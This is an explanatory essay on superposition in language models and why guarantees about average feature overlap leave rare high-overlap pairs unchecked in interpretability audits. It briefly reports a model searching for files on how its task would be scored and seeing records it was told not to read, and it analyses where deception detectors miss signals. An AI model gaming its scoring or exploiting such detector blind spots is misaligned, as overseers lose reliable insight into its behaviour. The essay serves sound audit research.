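# Rare high-overlap feature pairs and what average-overlap guarantees leave out of interpretability audits

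## What does it mean for two features in a neural network to overlap?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. AI companies have begun to use it to audit language models before release, looking for signs of deception, for example, or signs that the model recognises it is being tested. Much of this work involves measuring features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Because networks store more features than they have room to keep apart, a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of the others. This error is probably tiny for most pairs of features, so any serious error would come from the exceptional pairs that overlap much more.

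### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation vector, a list of D numbers, where D is often in the thousands. People usually can't interpret these numbers individually. Researchers usually assume that the vector is a sum of contributions from different features, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature has one fixed vector, its feature direction, and an active feature adds that vector multiplied by the feature's strength. For a French sentence about a dog, the sum would include some amount of the "French" direction, some amount of the "dog" direction, and contributions from any other active features.

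In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that only this last step has to be linear. A network can use arbitrarily complicated computation to work out from raw text that a sentence is French. The hypothesis also has exceptions. Some models lay out days of the week and months of the year on circles in a plane instead of along single directions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Most of the theory sets such cases aside.

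The overlap of two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. If both directions have length 1, the overlap is their dot product.

A space of D dimensions has room for at most D mutually perpendicular directions, so a sheet of paper has room for two. When a layer with D dimensions represents N features and N is larger than D, some of the features must overlap, which is called superposition. N and D alone do not determine how the overlap is distributed, so it could be small across all pairs or large in a few of them.

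Superposition is easy to confuse with a more visible phenomenon, in which a single neuron (one entry of the activation vector) responds to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two with an example in which two features lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, yet the features have zero overlap and no information is lost. A list of neurons that respond to several features is therefore weak evidence about overlap, and an auditor has to look at the feature directions.

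### What a detector measures

To measure feature i, a probe or a later layer of the network takes the dot product of the activation vector with a readout direction. Write rᵢ for that readout direction, fⱼ for the feature direction of feature j, sⱼ for its strength, and e for the residual, meaning anything in the activations that the features do not account for. The reading then splits into parts, as Shi and colleagues set out:

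reading of i = (rᵢ · fᵢ) sᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (rᵢ · fⱼ) sⱼ + rᵢ · e

The part with sᵢ is the signal. The sum over the other active features is the cross-talk, also called interference.

Suppose two features, A and B, have directions of length 1 and an overlap of 0.3, and the detector for A uses A's own direction as its readout. If A is absent and B is active at strength 5, the signal is 0 and the cross-talk is 0.3 × 5, so the detector reads 1.5. With a threshold of 1, that is a false alarm. If the overlap is instead −0.3 and A is present at strength 2, with B still at 5, the signal is 2 and the cross-talk is −1.5, so the detector reads 0.5 and misses A. At these strengths, each error occurs once the overlap exceeds 0.2 in size. Any pair beyond that limit is a collision, meaning the two features overlap enough for one to materially change the other's reading.

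A strong B is enough to cause the false alarm, but the miss requires A and B to be active on the same input, which may almost never happen if each is rare. Cross-talk also adds up across features. Five features that each overlap with A by only 0.05, all active at strength 5, contribute a total of 1.25, which is enough to cause a false alarm even though no single pair overlaps much.

The detector can use a readout direction other than A's own. For example, if A is (1, 0) and B is roughly (0.3, 0.954), the readout direction (1, −0.314) has a dot product of 1 with A and 0 with B, so it removes the cross-talk from B however strong B is. This works for a known source of interference, but when N exceeds D, no choice of readout directions cancels all the cross-talk for all the features.

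*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's readout direction can be almost perpendicular to its feature direction, and that different features can have almost the same direction and still be readable. Both cases require vectors of unusual length. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each feature's readout must lie near its own direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Overlaps between feature directions are therefore a fair guide to cross-talk only when the readouts have ordinary length. The formula uses rᵢ · fⱼ, the dot product of one feature's readout with another feature's direction, so that is the number to check when it is available.

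### Why networks put up with it

Most potential cross-talk between overlapping features never occurs, mainly because any given feature is absent from nearly all inputs. For example, few sentences mention dogs, and fewer are about dogs and in French.

Many networks can also filter out small cross-talk by adding a constant, called a bias, and then applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the detector for A has a bias of −0.4. If B is active at strength 1, the cross-talk of 0.3 becomes −0.1, and the ReLU replaces it with zero. If B is active at strength 5, the cross-talk is 1.5, and 1.1 remains after the filter. A more negative bias could remove that too, but the detector would then miss A whenever A was weak. The filter therefore works well for frequent, small cross-talk but does little about a large overlap with a strong feature.

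Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can learn this arrangement in training, without anyone designing it. Its input is N artificial features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into D numbers. To reconstruct each feature, it takes the dot product of those numbers with the feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse, it keeps all five. If they are also equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours overlap by about 0.31 and the remaining pairs by about −0.81.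 Without the ReLU, the same network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

The smallest case is the most instructive one. Two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so their overlap is −1, the worst there is. A ReLU readout still recovers both perfectly on any input that contains at most one of them at a time. If both are active at equal strength they cancel to zero, and the readout finds neither. Shi and colleagues work out the score for features that are simply on or off, independently of each other. If each is active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. That is an excellent average for a code that fails every single time the two features meet. (A purely linear readout gets 50%, however rare the features are.)

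Elhage and colleagues explain why training can leave two rare features overlapping by writing the loss as a weighted average over inputs with no active features, one, two and so on. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature get almost all the weight. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so negative overlap adds nothing to the loss. Training therefore does little to prevent overlap that causes errors only when both rare features are active.

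Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. The features in these models are synthetic and, in the experiments above, independent of one another, whereas many real features are correlated. When the researchers tried correlated features, the geometry changed. The toy models do show that a network trained in the ordinary way can have both very large overlaps and very good average performance. We would need evidence from full-size models to know whether such overlaps change what those models do.

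### Probes, sparse autoencoders and the claims of an audit

Nobody hands an auditor the list of feature directions. Auditors have to estimate them, and two instruments do most of the linear work.

A linear probe is a readout direction learned from labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage and deception, describes a typical probe, which takes the dot product of an activation vector with a learned weight vector, divides by a fixed scale and adds an offset. The researchers fit the weights on transcripts labelled for whether they contain a falsehood, and leave the language model itself frozen. This fitting can tilt the probe away from features that cause errors in the training transcripts, but not away from a feature that never appears in them.

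A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Each unit, or latent, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector is a readout direction that determines how strongly the latent fires, usually together with a bias and a ReLU-like filter. The decoder vector is an estimate of a feature direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activations. Researchers say "latent" rather than "feature" because a latent may not correspond to any feature the model has.

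Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one way auditors use these readings. The company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It then sampled transcripts from training, took the highest value each latent reached in each one, and flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude-based software sorted the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, and people read the most worrying.

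Some of the resulting claims are that a feature was present. For example, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched a filesystem for files on how its task would be scored. This shows only that the latent's reading was high, which can come from signal, cross-talk or residual. Here the behaviour in the transcript fits the label, which considerably strengthens the claim, and human reviewers may notice cases where it does not fit.

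The absence of active features is harder to interpret. In another episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote too broad a search query and saw the answer to its task. According to the system card, no concerning features were active as it wrote the query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". That may well be right, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time. But low readings support a conclusion about intent only if the dictionary contains the relevant latents, they fire when they should, and nothing else active at that moment pushed them down. The flagging pipeline sends false alarms to a reviewer, but not transcripts in which a feature was missed.

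A low detector reading is ambiguous even before considering overlap, because detectors can miss features that are present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concerns a model that switches to French when given a trigger phrase. Probes trained on natural French text recognised natural French at every layer but missed the triggered signal between layers 17 and 26, even though it was causally active there. The researchers suspected that the signal had moved to directions perpendicular to the usual French one, but they could not confirm this because the usual direction was well defined only in the first few layers. Misses can also have causes unrelated to cross-talk. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE for the small model Gemma-2-2B in which a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", which had its own more specific latent.

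Auditors now have tools other than linear readouts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its internal analysis on natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these as pairs of language models in which one turns an activation vector into a text description and the other rebuilds the vector from the text. These autoencoders have no single readout direction, so the formula above does not describe their errors. Their descriptions can include invented details, as Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card.

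### The typical pair and every pair

People usually expect little cross-talk because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In D dimensions, their cosine varies around zero by about 1/√D. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), a paper on how language models judge claims in different languages, gives this figure as 0.016 for D = 4,096. If the cosine in the example were 0.016 instead of 0.3, B at strength 5 would add 0.08 to the reading of A, far below the threshold of 1.

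That describes the typical pair, and a large model has many pairs. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with roughly 12 million latents that ever fire. The number of latents is not the number of features, but it is good enough as an order of magnitude, and 12 million directions make about 72 trillion pairs. If one pair in a billion overlapped heavily, there would be 72,000 such pairs, and they would barely change the average overlap. Elhage and colleagues touch on the same distinction in a footnote that compares the sum of squared overlaps, which governs the loss in their linear model, with coherence, the largest single overlap in the dictionary.

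An auditor who relies on a deception detector needs to know how much that particular detector overlaps with the features active in the cases that matter. The detector could be almost perpendicular to every feature in its test set and still overlap by 0.3 with a feature the test set didn't contain.

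## What do guarantees about average overlap promise, and what do they leave open?

When a layer stores N features in D dimensions and N exceeds D, those two numbers set a minimum for the average squared overlap between features. Researchers use this average to predict how a model's performance improves with width, to compare SAEs, and to bound the side effects of editing a feature. It works fairly well for all three purposes, but it puts almost no limit on the overlap of any particular pair.

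### The smallest possible average

Suppose all N feature directions have length 1. Their overlaps form a table with N rows and N columns, where the entry in row i and column j is fᵢ · fⱼ. This table is the Gram matrix of the dictionary. Each diagonal entry is a direction's overlap with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to N.

The table has N eigenvalues, and linear algebra supplies three facts about them. None is negative, and they add up to the diagonal sum, N. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the table. And at most D of them are nonzero, because all the directions lie in a space of D dimensions. If D numbers add up to N, the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals N/D, and it is then N²/D. The squared entries of the table therefore add up to at least N²/D. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

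Σ over i ≠ j of (fᵢ · fⱼ)² ≥ N²/D − N = N(N − D)/D

The sum has N(N − 1) terms, since it counts each pair twice. Dividing by that number gives the smallest possible mean squared overlap, (N − D)/(D(N − 1)), which is close to 1/D when N is much larger than D. The largest squared overlap must be at least the mean, so

largest overlap ≥ √((N − D)/(D(N − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper on telling signals apart. It guarantees that some pair overlaps by at least this much, but it sets no upper limit, so it doesn't rule out pairs with higher overlap.

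A dictionary can also have the smallest possible total squared overlap while its individual overlaps differ, as Shi and colleagues point out. The regular pentagon from the toy models has the minimum total, 7.5, although neighbours overlap much less than the other pairs do. For four directions in a plane, the minimum is 4. Spacing them 45 degrees apart achieves this, with neighbours overlapping by 0.71 in absolute value and the other pairs perpendicular. Taking two perpendicular directions and using each for two features also achieves it, but then two pairs have an overlap of 1, and no readout of any kind can distinguish the features that share a direction.

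### One pair among 134 million

The same thing happens at a more realistic size, such as a dictionary of N = 16,384 features with D = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. These features form about 134 million pairs. The smallest possible mean squared overlap is 1/806, and random directions average 1/768. At the random average, the squared overlaps add up to about 174,750, counting each pair once.

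If we move one direction until it overlaps with another by 0.9, the total rises by about 0.81, the square of 0.9, and the mean rises by about 5 parts in a million. Drawing a new set of random directions would typically change the total by about 21, so nobody could detect the pair from the total. But in the earlier example of A and B, an overlap of 0.9 would raise the detector's false reading of A from 1.5 to 4.5.

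Suppose instead that we draw 8,192 directions at random and give each a twin at an overlap of 0.9. All 16,384 features now have a serious collision, but the twins make up only 8,192 of the 134 million pairs. They add about 6,600 to the sum of squared overlaps, which raises the mean by 3.8%. Someone who knew that the remaining directions were random could detect that rise, but for a trained model, probably no one knows the right baseline to within 4%.

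Markov's inequality shows how many bad pairs a given mean permits. If M pairs each overlap by at least t, they contribute at least M × t² to the total by themselves. M therefore cannot exceed the total divided by t². For a mean of 1/768 the limits are:

| Overlap of at least | Most pairs the mean permits | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,940,000 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 699,000 | 0.52% |
| 0.9 | 216,000 | 0.16% |
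| 1 | 175,000 | 0.13% |

These limits are useful for questions about a pair picked at random, which has at most a 1 in 622 chance of overlapping by 0.9 or more. They are much less useful for questions about one particular feature, because 216,000 such pairs would be enough to give every feature in the dictionary about 26 near-duplicates.

Geometry does not rule out the bad cases that the inequality allows. For example, a dictionary could assign 21 or 22 features to each of 768 perpendicular directions. Every feature would then have at least 20 exact duplicates, and 166,656 pairs would have an overlap of 1. All the other pairs would have an overlap of 0, so the mean squared overlap would be about 1/805, which is lower than for random directions. Training is very unlikely to produce this dictionary, because the dictionary can distinguish only 768 things, but a low mean squared overlap does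 not rule it out.

### Predicting a model's loss

The loss of a model is a measure of its average error, so it makes sense that average overlap would predict it. If the terms that make up a feature's cross-talk are as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and the expected square of their sum is roughly

k × (average squared strength) × (mean squared overlap)

With 50 features active at strength 1 and D = 768, the mean squared cross-talk is 50/768, or about 0.065, so the typical size of the cross-talk is the square root of that, about 0.26.

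Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested this reasoning on Elhage and colleagues' toy network. They used N = 10,000 equally frequent features, with about k = 50 active at a time, and varied the network's width, D. Their approximation treats the cross-talk on every represented feature as random noise with the same variance, calculated from the smallest possible mean squared overlap. It predicted the trained networks' loss well. In narrow networks, some features had no direction. Above a critical width, which grows roughly as k log(N/k), every feature had one, and the loss fell approximately as 1/D. The calculation doesn't use the overlap of any particular pair, which is fine for predicting loss because loss is an average over features and inputs.

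The best-known evidence from language models comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). To explain why larger language models have lower loss (the error in predicting the next token), Liu, Liu and Gore propose that overlap causes part of the error, and that wider models have less of this error because the mean squared overlap falls as 1/D.

To test this, they examined the output head, the final matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They treated each token as a feature and its row of the matrix as the feature's direction. They computed the overlap of every pair of rows in models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/D, although they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

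They also measured the loss of these models on four text collections. They fitted it as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/Dᵃ, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred a = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

This is decent evidence that average overlap matters for loss, but the match in exponents could have other causes. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the error due to limited depth may fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the output head do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Tokens are also a special kind of feature, so a result about their rows may not hold for a feature like "deception" in a middle layer.

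Liu and Gore later separated the effects of width and depth in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026). They model the loss as a constant plus one term for limited training, one proportional to 1/D, and one proportional to 1/depth. With these exponents fixed in advance, the formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. They consider the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. When a developer divides computing power optimally, width accounts for a third of the avoidable loss under this formula. If that is right, average overlap is well worth a developer's attention.

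Average overlap is a much weaker guide to rare features, as the toy model of Liu and colleagues illustrates. In one set of experiments, they used 1,000 features of unequal frequency and D dimensions, with D between 10 and 100, and adjusted the training so that every feature got a direction. The most frequent features, about D²/2 of them, had mean squared overlaps close to the theoretical minimum. The rarer features had larger mean squared overlaps, always above 1/D. In some runs the rarer features' mean squared overlap was around 1, meaning that many of them pointed in almost the same direction, and it hardly fell as D increased.

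The loss could follow 1/D anyway, since errors on rare features contribute little to it. Liu and colleagues varied how steeply feature frequency declines by making the i-th most common feature appear in proportion to 1/iᵅ. The loss fell as about 1/D for α up to about 1.5, which they explain by saying that the small overlaps of the frequent features dominate the loss in that range. For steeper declines, the rare features began to control the loss exponent. They measured α close to 1 for tokens in ordinary text, so a language model whose loss follows 1/D closely could still have many collisions among its rare features.

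The study's measurements don't show whether the four model families contain nearly identical feature pairs. For each model, the study recorded the mean and variance of the overlaps but not the largest one. Recording the largest would have taken almost no extra computation, since the program had already computed the overlap of every pair. The study's derivation linking overlap to language-model loss also assumes that each overlap is small, so it doesn't apply to nearly identical pairs.

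### Comparing dictionaries

Averages are also useful for detecting faults that affect a whole dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs that use the wrong number of active latents. They generated artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average, and trained SAEs to recover them. An SAE with 11 active latents found the true features. An SAE limited to 5 active latents mixed correlated features in every latent. One with 18 also learned mixtures, though many of its latents were correct.

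Reconstruction error, the usual score, was misleadingly lower for the faulty SAE than for a dictionary of the true features (2.73 versus 4.88 with 5 active latents). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried the mean absolute overlap over all pairs of latents, which was lowest at the correct number of active latents, 11. This measure is valuable because it needs only the SAE's own directions, and nobody knows the true features of a real model.

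The fault raised the average because it affected so many latents. The mean absolute overlap is even less sensitive to isolated pairs than the mean squared overlap, because squaring gives large values more weight. In the example with 16,384 features, giving every feature a twin with an overlap of 0.9 would raise the mean absolute overlap by less than 0.2%.

Some comparisons use a measure that depends on the worst feature. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares several types of SAE by the Babel function. For a chosen number r, this function adds up each direction's r largest overlaps with other directions and returns the largest sum. With r = 1, this is the coherence, the largest overlap in the dictionary. Among the standard designs, SAEs with an ordinary ReLU had the highest values and TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, had the lowest. Low overlaps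 elsewhere in the dictionary can't offset a high-overlap pair in this measure, but a single value for the whole dictionary doesn't show whether the worst direction is one an auditor cares about.

### Editing a feature

Researchers often test what a feature does by changing its strength and observing the model's output. If the feature overlaps with others, the edit also changes the readings of those features. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a bound on the resulting error.

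Their theorem concerns a simplified model. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions of length 1, and the model reads each feature with its own direction, without a bias or a ReLU. A matrix A turns the readings into scores for the possible outputs, which the model converts into probabilities. The edit adds an amount δ to the strength of feature j. The error is the squared difference between the model's output probabilities and those of an ideal model that reads every strength perfectly. Its expected value satisfies

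error after editing j ≤ ½‖A‖² × (C + δ² × Σ over i ≠ j of (fᵢ · fⱼ)²)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and C is the expected squared cross-talk before the edit, summed over all features. The last part is the edit's contribution, which depends on how much feature j overlaps with the other features.

Miller and colleagues then average over all the features that one might edit. Suppose that k randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ². Writing q for the mean squared overlap, the bound becomes

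average error ≤ ½‖A‖² × (N − 1) × q × (kσ² + δ²)

Halving the mean squared overlap therefore halves the bound. This guarantee suits someone who edits features at random and wants to limit the expected damage. The first inequality is better for someone who plans to edit one particular feature, because it contains that feature's own overlaps.

A twin can be hard to detect even from the first inequality. With N = 16,384 and D = 768, the squared overlaps of one random direction with all the others add up to about 21.3, and a twin with an overlap of 0.9 raises this to 22.1. An edit of size 5 changes the typical reading by about 0.18 and the twin's reading by 4.5. In a real network, a bias and a ReLU might remove thousands of changes of 0.18, but probably not the change of 4.5. The theorem's model doesn't filter out the small changes, so they make up most of the bound, and the twin's change adds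 only 4% even though it is the one that matters.

A small numerical test in the same paper happens to show that a dictionary with a low mean overlap can still contain pairs that overlap heavily. Miller and colleagues compared three dictionaries of 12 directions in 8 dimensions, with mean squared overlaps of 0.071, 0.138 (the random dictionary) and 0.855. As they expected, the error after an edit was smaller when the mean was lower, though they note that their bounds were "not tight". They built the dictionary with the lowest mean from 8 perpendicular directions and 4 more, each a combination of two of the originals. Following their recipe gives two pairs that overlap by 0.95, even though the dictionary's mean is about half that of the random one.

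They also tested the idea on a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They started with an SAE with 65,536 latents, for the activations after layer 13 of 26, and trained it further on mathematics problems with a penalty on the squared overlaps of its decoder directions. They then froze those directions, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They did this with three penalty strengths and once with no penalty.

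For the main test, they found 12 latents that stood for men's first names and chose 30 word problems about men. Whenever a name's latent was active, they switched it off and switched on the latent for another name, which gave 3,960 combinations. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In another trial, they replaced "Mike" with a latent for aquariums, and the model correctly solved the problem about someone called Aquaman.

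The improvement in name swaps also appeared in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it is probably real. The evidence on side effects is more mixed. The share of the original answer's text that survived the swap in the same order was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one. The two weaker penalties reduced it to 0.746 and 0.730, even though they also reduced average overlap. A comparison of which latents were active before and after the swap showed the same pattern. The strongest penalty also left the SAE using only about two thirds as many latents as without a penalty, which may account for some of the difference. As Miller and colleagues point out, a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so these edits were unlikely to damage the answer.

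The penalty does not guarantee low overlap for any individual pair. Computing it for all 65,536 latents at every training step would have taken too much compute, so Miller and colleagues drew 1,024 at random each time. Each draw includes one latent in 64, so a given pair comes up only about once in 4,100 steps. When a high-overlap pair comes up, the penalty pushes it apart more strongly than an ordinary pair, because the push is proportional to the overlap, but the penalty does nothing to keep that pair apart until it is drawn again.

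They checked the result in a similar way, drawing 100 samples of 1,024 latents and reporting the sum of squared overlaps. They drew only from latents that were active at least once on the test problems, so the check excluded any latent for something absent from school mathematics, regardless of what it overlapped with.

An appendix to the paper restates an older theorem that does hold for every input. It gives a condition under which no two different combinations of up to k active features can produce the same activation vector:

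k < ½ × (1 + 1/largest overlap)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still work. It depends on the largest overlap, and the mean cannot replace it. In the example with 16,384 features, the Welch bound allows a largest overlap as low as 0.035, which would guarantee recovery of up to 14 active features. If a single pair overlaps by 0.9, the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time.

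## How large does the largest overlap get when directions are random?

A low mean squared overlap permits many high-overlap pairs but doesn't make them likely. The natural baseline is a dictionary whose feature directions are uniformly random. For the earlier example of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this baseline has a typical overlap of 0.036 and a largest overlap of about 0.21. Two features with an overlap of 0.21 are far from duplicates, but one can set off the other's detector if it is strong enough.

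### The largest of many draws

As the number of draws increases, their average settles down, but the largest draw keeps growing. How large it gets depends on the number of draws and on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare. As a rule of thumb, the largest of n draws is near the value that a single draw has a 1 in n chance of exceeding.

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of landing further than x from zero falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The largest of a million draws is about 4.9 in absolute value, and the largest of a billion is about 6.1. If the chance fell as 1/x² instead, the largest draws would be around 1,000 and 32,000. Predicting the largest draw with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, therefore requires an accurate description of the tail, not just the mean and variance.

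### The overlap of two random directions

One way to produce a random direction is to draw D independent numbers g₁, …, g_D from the normal distribution above and divide the resulting vector by its length. No direction in the space is special, so we can place the first axis along the other feature's direction. The overlap ρ is then the first coordinate, and its square is

ρ² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_D²)

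The squared overlap between two random directions in D dimensions is distributed like the share that one squared normal number contributes to the sum of D of them. This share follows a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution. Its mean is 1/D, because the D shares have the same distribution and add up to 1. The typical overlap, taken as the square root of that mean, is 1/√D.

The probability density of ρ itself is proportional to

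(1 − ρ²)^((D − 3)/2)

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In 768 dimensions the exponent is 382.5, so the density at an overlap of 0.1 is 1/47 of its value at zero, and at 0.2 it is about one six-millionth of that value.

Near zero, this curve is almost identical to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√D. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles in a large random dictionary also approach a normal distribution centered at 90 degrees as N and D grow. They present the result as a precise form of the folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. Because the result describes most pairs but not the most extreme angles, they derived separate laws for those.

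### One feature against all the others

Suppose an auditor cares about one feature, such as deception. With that feature's direction fixed, its overlaps with the other N − 1 random directions are independent draws from the distribution above. The chance that none of them exceeds x in size is therefore

P(one feature's largest overlap ≤ x) = [F(x²)]^(N − 1)

where F(x²) is the chance that a single squared overlap is at most x². This formula comes from the appendix on geometry by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known. The standard version of the benchmark happens to have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

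The rule of thumb gives a quick approximation. A single overlap exceeds x in size with a probability of roughly e^(−Dx²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for x gives

one feature's largest overlap ≈ √(2 ln N / D)

which is 0.159 for the example. The exact formula gives a median of 0.147 and a mean of just under 0.15. About 95% of features have a largest overlap between 0.133 and 0.172. The approximation comes out somewhat high because it overstates the tail. At an overlap of 0.15, the true probability is about a sixth of e^(−Dx²/2).

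Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report an average of about 0.15, but their appendix gives the approximation as √(ln N / D), without the factor of 2. That formula gives 0.11, which is too low, because a random feature in this dictionary overlaps by more than that with about 29 others. Their figure agrees with the exact formula, so the error doesn't seem to have affected the benchmark.

### The closest pair in the dictionary

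The largest overlap in the whole dictionary is the maximum over about N²/2 pairs. The logarithm of N²/2 is roughly 2 ln N, twice the logarithm for a single feature, so the approximation becomes

largest overlap of any pair ≈ √(4 ln N / D)

This equals 0.225 for the example. Going from 16,383 comparisons to 134 million raises the expected maximum by a factor of only about √2.

An exact treatment has to account for dependence among the overlaps, because 134 million of them come from 16,384 directions. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, handled this by showing that any two overlaps are independent of each other, even when the two pairs share a feature. If the shared direction is held fixed, the other two directions are independent of each other, and each one's overlap with the shared direction has the same distribution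 wherever that direction points.

Any two overlaps are independent, which is enough for the Chen–Stein method to show that the number of pairs overlapping by more than x approximately follows a Poisson distribution when such pairs are rare. If λ is the expected number of these pairs, the chance that there are none is approximately e^(−λ). For 16,384 features, setting e^(−λ) to one half gives a median of 0.209 for the largest overlap. The error bound in the proof by Cai and colleagues is below 0.002 at this median. The largest overlap lies between 0.199 and 0.227 in 95% of random dictionaries of this size.

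The limiting law describes this spread for large N and D. Writing L for the largest overlap,

P(D L² − 4 ln N + ln ln N ≤ y) → exp(−e^(−y/2) / √(8π))

The right-hand side is a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the maximum of many draws from a thin-tailed distribution. The 4 ln N term gives the leading-order size, and the ln ln N term corrects for the overstated tail. With N = 16,384 and D = 768, the law gives a median of 0.211, which is much closer to 0.209 than the leading-order value of 0.225 is.

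Cai and Jiang proved that this version holds only if ln N grows more slowly than √D. When the two grow in proportion, the distribution shifts slightly towards smaller overlaps. In the example, ln N is about a third of √D, so the shift is not quite negligible. They also give a version that replaces −D L² with D ln(1 − L²) and remains valid as long as ln N is small compared with D. Its median for the example is 0.208.

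The result doesn't depend much on how the random vectors are produced. In *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, Cai and Jiang (2011) proved the same law for vectors with independent random entries from many other distributions, including entries that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, under tighter limits on N. The result depends more on the directions being independent of one another, and there is no reason to expect that of directions learned in training.

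L includes both positive and negative overlaps, but a single interfering feature can cause a false alarm only if its overlap is positive. The largest positive overlap corresponds to the smallest angle, and Cai and colleagues give the law for that angle. Its constant is half as large, because each pair is half as likely to exceed a given positive value as to exceed it in absolute value. This lowers the median of the maximum only slightly, from 0.209 to about 0.205.

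The formulas for a single feature and for all pairs are easy to mix up. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives √(2 ln N / D) for the largest overlap among all pairs and cites Cai and Jiang, whose theorem has a 4 instead of the 2. In the example, about 1,270 pairs exceed the textbook formula's maximum.

Even the correct value for the largest overlap, 0.209, makes the earlier recovery guarantee for every input very weak. The guarantee holds only when at most two features are active at a time, whereas SynthSAEBench has 34 active on average.

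### A billion features

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it makes sense to try a much larger number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare their benchmark to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists that model's width as 2,304 dimensions. The exact calculations for the two cases give:

| | 16,384 features, D = 768 | 1 billion features, D = 2,304 |
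|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap, 1/√D | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| One feature's largest overlap, median | 0.147 | 0.128 |
| Approximation √(2 ln N / D) | 0.159 | 0.134 |
| Largest overlap of any pair, median | 0.209 | 0.182 |
| Approximation √(4 ln N / D) | 0.225 | 0.190 |

The larger dictionary has 61,000 times as many features, but its largest overlap is lower because it has three times as many dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably describe the two as roughly equivalent, although the benchmark is slightly harsher, with an average largest overlap per feature of 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the larger dictionary.

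The worst pair overlaps about 5.8 times as much as the typical pair in the smaller dictionary and 8.7 times as much in the larger one. An auditor who used 1/√D as a safety margin would greatly underestimate the worst pair's overlap, even if the directions were random. For one detector chosen in advance, the relevant figure is that feature's largest overlap, which is still four to six times the typical value.

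### Why chance does not produce near-duplicates

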